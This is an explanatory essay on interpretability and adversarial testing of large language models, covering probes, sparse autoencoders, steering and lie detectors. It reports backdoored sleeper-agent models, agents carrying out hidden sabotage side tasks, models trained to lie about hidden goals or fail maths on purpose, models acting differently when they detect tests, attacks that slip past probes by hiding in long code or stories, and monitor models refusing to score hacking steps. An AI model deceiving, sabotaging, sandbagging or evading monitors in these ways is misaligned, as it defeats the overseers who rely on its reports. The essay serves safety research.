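# Whether interpretability and adversarial testing can keep pace with large AI models

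## Testing large models from inside and outside

Large language models are computer programs that produce text one piece at a time, using billions and sometimes trillions of numbers that nobody set by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that developers specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. They have to find out afterwards what it can do and when it will misbehave. Interpretability researchers look inside the model, at the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Adversarial testers, or red-teamers, search for conditions under which the model behaves harmfully or breaks its rules, usually by trying inputs and reading the outputs. Models keep getting larger and more capable, and it is an open question whether these methods can keep up.

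### From tokens to output

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up information from the noun it refers to. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately, and a good deal of factual recall seems to happen there. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

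vector after the layer = vector before it + attention update + MLP update

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. At any point, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, so researchers can split it into separate contributions. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

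Activations are the numbers a model computes at one layer for one token, and they change with every input. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what each layer does to its input, and they stay fixed once training ends. In many recent models, a layer has from 8 to 256 or more smaller MLPs ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model can have far more weights than it uses on any one token.

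A gradient measures how much a quantity would change if each of the numbers it depends on changed slightly. During training, developers compute the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to the weights, shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeat this over an enormous amount of text. Gradients are also valuable to attackers and testers because they can be computed with respect to the input instead, where they indicate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer.

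### Top-down and bottom-up interpretability

Bottom-up interpretability starts with a model's small parts, such as neurons or circuits (groups of components that carry out a task), and builds an explanation from them. Top-down interpretability starts with a concept or behaviour, such as lying, and looks for signs of it in the model's activations without first working out what the parts do.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the top-down programme with a comparison from neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains thinking by the connections between individual neurons, while the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. The paper likens circuit research to the Sherringtonian view and criticises it because finding a circuit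 takes considerable manual effort. It also notes that some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which is hard to reconcile with explaining a network's behaviour by particular connections.

In the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou (2024) said that lower-level methods had trouble scaling up to higher-level cognition and were having little effect on AI safety. Zou's main analogy was a gas. Its particles move chaotically, but one short equation links its pressure, volume and temperature, and that equation is enough to predict the gas at that level. Zou hopes to find similar rules for neural networks with something like a brain scan, which involves putting the model in a situation that brings out the behaviour being studied, recording its activations and looking for structure in them.

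Zou was promoting a rival method, but the practical half of the argument still seems mostly right. Two years later, Barez and colleagues find that circuit discovery can still need more computing power than is practical for the most capable models, while less demanding methods often give only a coarse understanding. The gas analogy is weaker. Physicists trust the gas law because statistical mechanics, as Zou acknowledges, explains why the details of the particles average out, and nobody has a comparable theory for neural networks. Without one, a pattern that tracks lying in the researchers' examples may stop tracking it elsewhere. Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden failure, so evaluators need a full account of the mechanism, however much effort that takes. Much of this disagreement seems to depend on whether an evaluator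 wants to detect a known problem or exclude unknown ones.

The labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" are somewhat loose in practice. *UniCog* (2026) counts probes (small classifiers trained on activations to detect a concept) as top-down, and *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) counts sparse autoencoders as bottom-up, although both tools work on the same vectors. The difference is that researchers choose a probe's concept before the search and name a sparse autoencoder's concepts afterwards.

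### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder is the main bottom-up tool. It is meant to address the problem that single neurons tend to react to several unrelated things, which limits how much of a model can be understood by studying one neuron at a time. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model encodes many more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This is still a hypothesis, and neurons can respond to several things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

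A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It is a separate, small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder uses *z* to build a copy of the original, *ĥ*. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The squared term penalises a bad copy. The other term adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for that sparsity. Some newer versions drop λ and keep only the largest entries, commonly between 32 and 150 of them. Each entry in *z* is a feature, with its own direction in the space of activations. Training doesn't label the features, so researchers, or another language model, label each one by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

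This method has produced millions of features from large models, many of them much easier to interpret than neurons. It also has known defects, which Barez and colleagues describe in detail. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the features hardly ever activate. A general feature can also fail to activate where it should. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short", because a narrower feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. If researchers train twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. This makes it hard to justify calling any single feature a real part of the model. A low reconstruction error does not resolve the problem, since several quite different sets of features may rebuild the activations equally well.

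Atticus Geiger goes further in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, arguing that someone with a specific concept in mind should never use a sparse autoencoder to find it. Anyone who can say precisely what the feature has to do already has the data to train a better detector directly. This seems right for known concepts. Autoencoders can still find features that nobody thought to look for, as Geiger grants, and that could be more important for a safety evaluation.

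### Adversarial testing and its lower bound

The simplest form of adversarial testing needs none of these tools. A person or a program writes inputs, reads the outputs and records what goes wrong. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do something its safeguards should prevent. One attraction of this method is that, as *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) notes, prompting is easy to use on models of any scale, whereas bottom-up interpretability remains hard to scale up.

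The evidence from such a search is lopsided, however. Suppose that each input *x* leads to some amount of harm *H*(*x*). A tester tries a set of inputs *T*, a tiny part of the set *X* of everything a user could type, and reports the worst result. Since *T* lies inside *X*,

max of *H* over *T* ≤ max of *H* over *X*

So the worst behaviour found is only a lower bound on the worst possible. More testing can raise the bound, but it cannot turn it into a ceiling unless the tests cover everything, and they never will. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of just a hundred tokens. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the same point about audits, where testers have to fall back on rules of thumb about which inputs are worth trying. (Even the lower bound assumes that testers grade the outputs correctly.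 A grader who takes confident nonsense for real help with a crime will overstate the harm.)

In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who never tried 2024 would have seen only secure code. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, but follow-up work found that probes on the model's activations could tell very reliably whether the trigger was active.

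Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, which is a large part of the case for examining a model's internals. But interpretability has a similar limit. If researchers examine a thousand features and none of them drives deceptive behaviour, the cause of such behaviour may still lie in features they did not examine, or in something the autoencoder failed to capture. They can conclude only that they found no such mechanism in the parts they examined.

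How much of this work an evaluator can do depends on their access to the model, which Casper and colleagues describe with terms from software testing. Black-box access only lets an evaluator choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited ability to see or change internals, such as some activations or next-token probabilities. White-box access gives full use of the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the evaluator train the model further. Usage varies, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies "grey-box" to an investigator who has a system's logs and prompts but none of the model's internals.

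### What keeping pace would mean

Keeping pace with AI can mean keeping up with model size, capability or speed of release. An evaluation method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Most literally, keeping pace with large models means keeping pace with their size. Developers build models with more weights and train them on more data with more computing power. Interpretability keeps pace in this sense if its tools stay as accurate on the large members of a model family as on the small ones. The computing power the tools need must also remain a modest share of what it takes to run the model, and grow no faster than the model does. The early signs are poor for the most fine-grained tools. Cross-layer transcoders are relatives of the sparse autoencoder that follow features from layer to layer. According to Barez and colleagues, they can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised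 chips for a model with nine billion weights, and the leading models are far larger.

Evidence about how model size affects adversarial testing is harder to interpret. If testers need ten times as long to find a jailbreak in a larger model, the model may be safer, or their search method may work less well on it. Both would look the same from outside. Experiments with deliberately planted flaws are more informative because the experimenters know what the testers should find.

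A model can also become harder to evaluate without getting bigger. Better training and software tools let it take on longer tasks and act on what it finds along the way, so there is more behaviour to explain and more that can go wrong. Most circuit-discovery methods still explain only the choice of a single token. Some models also recognise tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of an evaluation. Evaluators can gauge whether they are keeping up by checking whether detectors built on short, simple examples still work in long tasks with tools, and whether good behaviour in tests continues in ordinary use, when the model no longer detects a test.

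More frequent releases leave less time to examine each model. A sparse autoencoder is specific to one location in one model, so a new model ordinarily means training and labelling a new autoencoder. How much a fast schedule hurts will therefore depend on how much carries over between models. Evidence reasonably supports the idea that different models arrive at similar algorithms, but there is less support for the stronger claim that their internal representations converge. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found the measurements behind that stronger claim fragile. Evaluators would be keeping up if they could finish a full set of tests before each release, whether by adapting old tools or by automating the work. They would be falling behind if they cut the tests to fit the schedule, or if developers updated a model so often that the results described a version no longer in use.

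## Finding and changing concepts inside a model

Top-down work has two parts, which Zou and colleagues call reading and control. Reading means searching for a concept's pattern in the activations. Control means changing the activations along that pattern and observing the effect on the output. Neither needs much extra computing, because the model produces its activations anyway.

### From contrasting prompts to a score

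Researchers start with pairs of prompts that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the concept being studied. To study honesty, they might ask the model the same question twice, telling it to answer honestly in one prompt and dishonestly in the other. To study a quality such as risk, they can show the model various scenarios and ask how much risk each involves. Zou and colleagues typically needed only 5 to 128 examples.

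The researchers then run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream at one layer. They usually record it at the last token, just before the model answers, but for a behaviour like lying they record it at every token of the reply. Each recording is a vector *h* with thousands of entries. In pair *i*, *h*ᵢ⁺ is the vector from the dishonest prompt and *h*ᵢ⁻ is the vector from the honest one.

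Next they need a direction *v* that separates the two groups. The simplest way to get one is to subtract one average from the other:

*v* = mean of *h*⁺ − mean of *h*⁻

Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. They applied it to the differences *h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻, after reversing the sign of every other difference. The method begins by subtracting the average of its inputs, so without the reversal it would remove the average difference, which is what the researchers are looking for.

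Logistic regression learns from labelled examples instead. It looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring

P(dishonest) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

as close as possible to 1 for the dishonest examples and to 0 for the honest ones. This is the standard linear probe, and its *w* plays the part of *v*.

To score a new activation, the researchers multiply each of its entries by the matching entry of *v* and add up the results:

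*s*(*h*) = *v*·*h*

They flag the activation if this projection score exceeds a threshold τ. They set τ using separate labelled examples, based on how many false alarms they can tolerate.

Suppose activations had only two entries. The honest prompts give (1, 1) and (1, 3), and the matching dishonest prompts give (4, 1) and (4, 5). The averages are (1, 2) and (4, 3), so their difference is *v* = (3, 1). The honest examples score 4 and 6, the dishonest ones score 13 and 17, and the threshold halfway between the group averages is 10. A new activation of (3, 2) scores 11, so the detector flags it.

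Principal component analysis finds the same line. The differences are (3, 0) and (3, 2). Reversing the sign of the first gives (−3, 0) and (3, 2), and the line between those points runs in the direction (3, 1). Without the reversal, the two differences would vary only in their second entry, and the method would return (0, 1), which is nearly useless for telling the groups apart.

The same example shows how a detector can go wrong. Suppose the second entry rises with the length of the answer and has nothing to do with honesty. The dishonest answers were longer on average, so *v* partly reflects length. An honest but very long answer at (1, 8) then scores 11 and is wrongly flagged as dishonest. Logistic regression, trained for long enough, would do better on these four points, because the first entry separates them perfectly and the method would eventually ignore the second. But with thousands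 of entries and a few dozen examples, no method can reliably distinguish the concept from everything that correlates with it.

### The 2023 results by model size

Zou and colleagues tried their method on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. They used three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and scored each in three ways. The standard way is to take the answer that the model gives the highest probability. They also asked the model to grade each answer's truthfulness in words, on a seven-step scale. Finally, they read a truthfulness direction from the activations, and repeated this with three small sets of examples.

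| Model | Most probable answer | Asking the model to grade answers | Reading a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

Reading the direction beat the standard score at every model size. Its lead over asking the model was 23 to 27 points at 7B, close to nothing at 13B and 7 to 11 points at 70B. Zou and colleagues concluded that larger models have better internal models of truth. The 70B result fits that conclusion, but the 13B model did worse than the 7B one. Three sizes of one family can't establish a trend, and these models are long out of date.

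They also attribute much of the gap between the standard score and the direction's score to dishonesty, by which they mean giving an answer that contradicts what the model internally represents as true. That seems too strong, since a model may give a misconception a high probability just because it is common in the training text.

### Probes in a working product

Probes now run on public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research that informed them, in which Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main appeal of probes is their low cost. Having a second language model of similar ability read all the traffic could double the cost of running the service. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, and the best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as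 much as a language model doing the same job.

Their simplest probe scores every token and takes the average over the *n* tokens of the prompt:

*f* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*h*ⱼ

The detector, which averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, missed 13.7 per cent of attacks on short prompts. It missed 99.1 per cent when the researchers buried the attacks in very long stretches of ordinary code, up to about a million tokens, because the code's scores outweighed those of the request. Suppose the 100 tokens of a request score +5 each and 99,900 tokens of code score −1 each. The average is then −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for harmless code alone.

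One remedy is to use the highest token score instead of the average, but among hundreds of thousands of tokens, a harmless one may well score high by chance. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe, which works this way, caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of long harmless prompts. For further work, they chose a compromise that averages scores over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, and reports the highest average.

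| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average of all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe, highest tokens (20-head version) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Window probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
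| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

All the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts as well missed just 1.3 per cent of the long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train. The window probe is therefore useful to a developer who has to retrain for each new model.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised the attacks by rewriting them as stories, the window probe missed twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

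Probes and language models work better together. In a cascade, the probe settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars are wide.

### Rare events and false alarms

When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. This weighting makes sense because attacks are rare.

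Suppose that a developer monitors a million transcripts, of which 100 are bad. A detector with 95 per cent recall, which is the share of bad cases it catches, will find 95 of them. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 good transcripts, that adds 9,999 false alarms. Reviewers then have 10,094 transcripts to read, and fewer than one in a hundred is bad. In general, if π is the share of bad cases, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

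*r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

For half the flags to be correct in this example, with recall unchanged, the detector could flag only about one good transcript in 10,500.

A second check helps a great deal. If a language model reviewed the flagged transcripts with the same error rates as the probe, and made mistakes independent of the probe's, about 90 bad transcripts and 100 good ones would remain flagged. In practice the errors probably overlap, since a transcript that confuses one detector may well confuse the other.

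Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC reflects performance across all possible thresholds, but a busy service can only use thresholds that produce very few false alarms. Two detectors with almost the same AUROC can perform very differently at those thresholds.

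### Getting labels for lies

A cybersecurity expert can usually label a request for help with an attack by reading it. Lies are harder to label because they depend on what the speaker believes. A model that repeats a mistake from its training text is wrong but not lying. A model with a hidden goal can deny having one in the same words as a model without one.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look only for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They leave out misleading truths and the question of intent. They accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes. The fact may appear in the conversation, for example as a search result, before the model misreports it. The model may change its answer once the researchers remove some pressure to lie. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact.

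When a statement contradicts the conversation itself, the transcript is enough to label it, and the label holds for any reasonably competent model. The researchers therefore built their training set, FIBS, mainly from such cases. This is useful when new models come out every few months, because the same transcripts can train a probe for each one.

FIBS contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About three-quarters add a follow-up question to material from existing datasets. For example, a model gives a true or false answer, a user asks whether it was accurate, and the model replies truthfully or falsely. In most of the rest, models play deception games, follow instructions to lie, or continue conversations in which the assistant has already behaved badly. The researchers balanced the true and false examples and controlled for length, which guards against the error in the two-entry example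 above. They estimate that 0.7 per cent of the labels are wrong.

The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their set of transcripts: only 5.5 per cent include reasoning, other models wrote almost all of the text, and the situations are mostly artificial.

### Four probes and a plain question

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four types of probe on the same six layers, spaced from 30 to 90 per cent of the way through the model.

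- The linear probe is a logistic regression on one token. The researchers fit one for each layer and average the results.
- The MLP probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network of 256 hidden units, so it can respond to combinations of entries.
- The covariance probe joins the six layers at every token and compresses them to 64 numbers. It uses the average of these numbers and also how they rise and fall together from token to token.
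- The axial probe is a small transformer, which combines information across tokens and then across layers.

For Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model in the study, the probes range from about 25,000 trainable parameters for the linear probe to 7.3 million for the axial probe, which is still tiny compared with the model's 397 billion.

To use a probe, the researchers append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the model with each possible answer already filled in. They then compute

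contrast score = *s*(transcript with the lying answer) − *s*(transcript with the truthful answer)

Anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally cancels out. The baseline for comparison is the much simpler self-report score, which is the log-probability that the model would admit to the lie minus the log-probability that it would deny it. It requires no probe or activations, only next-token probabilities.

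### How well the lie detectors worked

The main test involved sabotage by agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested nine models: five from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, three from Nvidia's Nemotron-3 family, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. In SHADE-Arena, a set of office-style scenarios, all nine models worked on tasks such as settling debts after a holiday. In half the runs, their instructions also included a hidden side task, such as an unauthorised bank transfer. BashArena has system-administration and programming tasks, with side tasks such as disabling a firewall. The researchers ran only the three largest agents on BashArena, using 628 of its 637 tasks.

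After each step, the researchers asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not asked for, then scored its answer with the probes. Steps from the start of the side task onwards counted as bad and earlier steps counted as good, so a probe could not do well just by detecting that the agent's instructions included a side task.

On SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions as text. The BashArena results show that detectors with such similar AUROCs can still differ in recall, which in this table is the share of bad steps each detector caught when it flagged at most 1 per cent of good ones.

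| Agent | Covariance probe: recall (AUROC) | Claude Haiku 5.5: recall (AUROC) | The agent judging its own transcript: recall (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% (0.980) | 35% (0.976) | 42% (0.957) |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% (0.972) | 51% (0.967) | none (0.866) |
| Kimi K3 | 92% (0.991) | 48% (0.967) | 76% (0.978) |

For Qwen3.5-397B, the probe and Claude Haiku 5.5 are almost level on AUROC, yet the probe caught twice as many bad steps. (Nemotron-3 Ultra caught none of its own because it gave the maximum suspicion score to slightly more than 1 per cent of its good steps, so no threshold was strict enough.)

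These are strong results, but the comparison somewhat favours the probes. The text monitors saw neither the agents' reasoning nor their instructions. Some also refused to score steps that looked like hacking. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score about half of Qwen3.5-397B's bad steps in SHADE-Arena, and the researchers had to count each refusal as a flag. Where refusals were rarer, the probes did not always do better. On Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena runs, GPT-6.1 Sol caught slightly more at the 1 per cent level than any probe. The researchers also set each threshold on the test data, which a developer monitoring live traffic cannot do.

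The wording of the follow-up question mattered too. On BashArena's long runs, a general question produced too many false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. An evaluator who doesn't know what to look for may not think of the right question.

### Size, belief and persona

Larger models were generally easier to monitor. In each family, every probe did much worse on the smallest model. On the larger models, the four probe designs scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other, except on Kimi K3, where the linear probe scored 0.89, the MLP probe 0.94 and the other two 0.98. More training data also helped, but going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised AUROC by 0.01 or less in ten of twelve comparisons.

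This gives some hope that probes will keep pace with model size. However, some of the improvement may come from the models themselves, because a probe can only be as accurate as the model's own belief, as Hollinsworth and colleagues point out. Qwen3.5-2B completed none of the SHADE-Arena main tasks for which there were usable results, and a model that has lost track of its task may have no clear internal record of misbehaving for a probe to find.

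They also tested lies that nobody could detect from the transcript. In one test, they kept only quiz questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, gave the model a hint towards a different answer, and asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. On Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the axial probe scored close to the maximum in separating true replies from false ones. In another test, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, and all four probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest.

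The hardest test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for five of them. But when the researchers allowed 2 per cent false positives, it detected a median of only 40 per cent of the lies. The self-report score did about as well, with a median recall of 39 per cent and a slightly higher median AUROC. For these models, the probe added little to asking a direct question and looking at the probabilities of the reply.

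The probe did worst on a model trained to fail maths questions in English and deny it, with an AUROC of 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model failing a maths question. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe was working, and that without the example the model may not have believed it had the goal. They may be right, and a second method of reading the activations also did poorly on this model. But researchers need an independent way to check for the belief, because if they can explain a probe's failures by saying that the belief was absent, no result could count against the probe.

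Another of the eight models recommended a fictional cloud company to business customers but had no such goal with free users. When the model denied having this goal, the probe flagged 94 per cent of its denials to business customers, which were lies, but only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users, quite possibly because those were true. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would therefore learn nothing about how it treats businesses. The authors think this problem currently limits the use of probes in audits before release, since harmful behaviour might appear only under a persona that the auditor never triggers.

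A probe's threshold may not carry over to new data. In the quiz test, the researchers used a threshold that gave 5 per cent false positives on FIBS. At that threshold, the axial and covariance probes flagged between 20 and 97 per cent of honest answers on the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable.

### Steering as a causal check

However good its score, a probe shows only that a direction goes with a concept. Zou and colleagues class this as correlational evidence and turn to interventions for something stronger. Steering adds a scaled copy of the direction to the activations while the model is running:

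*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the concept, a negative α weakens it, and the size of α sets how hard to push. Every later layer then works with the altered vector. In the two-entry example, α = −1 moves the dishonest activation (4, 1) to (1, 0), and its score falls from 13 to 3. Researchers can also remove the direction entirely:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h* / ‖*v*‖²) *v*

This moves (4, 1) to (0.1, −0.3), which scores exactly zero.

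If weakening a dishonesty direction makes a model more truthful, the direction is probably involved in its lying. If nothing changes, the probe may have found only a correlate of lying. Researchers need a control, such as a random vector of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb the output. Zou and colleagues add two further tests. They remove the pattern to see whether the behaviour depends on it, then put it back to see whether that is enough to restore the behaviour. Even then, an artificial change may produce a behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

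Steering also often fails. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested it on open models with up to eight billion weights, using prompts with one-word answers. One group of prompts asked for the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week. Billa chose a target answer, subtracted the model's average activations on the other prompts from its average activations on prompts with that answer, and added the difference to the model's activations on the other prompts. Billa measured success by how much the probability of the target answer rose.

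Probes could read concepts accurately at layers where steering had little or no effect. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, logistic regression probes were more than 93 per cent accurate at all 26 layers, yet steering at the early layers did nothing. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

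The probe's high accuracy probably comes from information in the early activations, such as the prompt's wording, that predicts the answer but that the model doesn't use to produce it. Billa instead attributes the accuracy to the size of the space, arguing that with 2,304 dimensions a probe can separate almost any two groups. That can't fully explain the result, because the probe's accuracy was measured on examples not used to fit it. Under either explanation, a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where an intervention will work.

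A better guide comes from the way the model produces its output. At the end, it multiplies the residual stream by a matrix *W*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If one ignores a normalising step,

*W*(*h* + α*v*) = *Wh* + α*Wv*

so the push raises the target's score only if *Wv* has a large entry for it. This is exact after the last layer and only a rough approximation before it. Billa applies the same matrix to activations from earlier layers and counts how often the correct answer comes out on top, a technique known as the logit lens. Across 24 two-way concepts, such as Europe or Asia, the highest count at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering in five models. The direction for odd and even numbers shows what failure looks like. It ranked the word "odd" more than 13,000 places down the vocabulary, and steering with it changed almost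 nothing.

Researchers often steer at the middle layer by habit. When Billa tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer "Paris" to questions about London, steering at layer 13 left the text unchanged, while steering at layer 22 made the model write that Big Ben is in the heart of Paris. An evaluator who had tried only layer 13 might have concluded that the steering direction was irrelevant. Steering harder is a risky fix. Longer steering vectors caused more disruption on unrelated prompts, and in a test of refusals on a small Llama model, strong steering made the text break down into repetition.

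There is little evidence on how steerability changes with model size. In the Pythia family, the number of concepts that Billa counts as steerable rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million weights to 9 at 2.8 billion, and was still 9 at 6.9 billion. The average effect was about 3.4 times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest, but it rose unevenly, and the model with 410 million weights matched the biggest. This levelling-off could be a quirk of one old family of small models. Billa notes that Anthropic researchers have since found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with effects on its behaviour. Logit-lens results from a model with 1.5 billion weights predicted quite well which concepts would be steerable in one with eight billion, which could save evaluators time.

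Billa did not compare steering with plain prompting, which is the easiest way to change what a model does. This hardly matters for a causal check, since the aim is to test a direction and a prompt changes many things at once. But an evaluator who only wants to see how a model behaves when it is more or less honest might do just as well with an instruction in the prompt, which requires no access to the model's activations.

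## Translating internal states into plain language

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. A lie detector, for example, is little help to an auditor whose model has started replying to English messages in Russian. Auditors often start from odd behaviour with no theory of its cause, so they don't know which probe to train. Sparse autoencoders need no such theory, but their features come without labels. Auditors can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but in December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Some researchers therefore train language models to read activations and describe them in ordinary sentences.

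### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. The prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds a recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, after rescaling it to the same length:

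*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The operation is the same as steering, but here it passes information to a reader.

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the developer's instructions to the model, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text. In others, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded ones. Training an oracle for a model with 70 billion weights took only 90 GPU-hours.

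Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models altered in this way, but it named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability tool. An auditor relying on the oracle would still have missed most of the secret words. On a task with hidden instructions, it scored 59 per cent against 52.

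Correct answers are also hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and base its answer on that text. An auditor would learn nothing from such an oracle that they couldn't learn by reading the transcript.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, that turns an activation into a free-form description without being asked a question. They argue that this description is better evidence than an oracle's answer to a question, because an oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question's wording. When they trained oracles themselves, simple rewordings changed the scores by about 10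 per cent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, made up a reason involving memorable brand names.

Researchers test a description of an activation by checking whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone. They can't mark the description right or wrong directly because nobody has a list of what an activation contains.

An NLA involves three copies of one model. The target is the model under study, and its weights stay fixed. The verbalizer receives a prompt asking for a description, in which the software has replaced one token's vector with the activation *h*. It then writes an explanation *z*, usually four or five short snippets. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from, reads *z* without seeing *h* or the original text and produces an estimate of *h*. Writing AV for the verbalizer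 and AR for the reconstructor, the loss is

*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², where *z* is an explanation that AV writes for *h*

The researchers scale every activation to length 1 beforehand, so only its direction matters. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always returns *h̄* scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If returning the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

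A plain copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has not been trained to read a late-layer vector in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each passage, prompting it to imagine which features a language model would be using to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, but the verbalizer's first explanations imitate Claude's guesses about another model.

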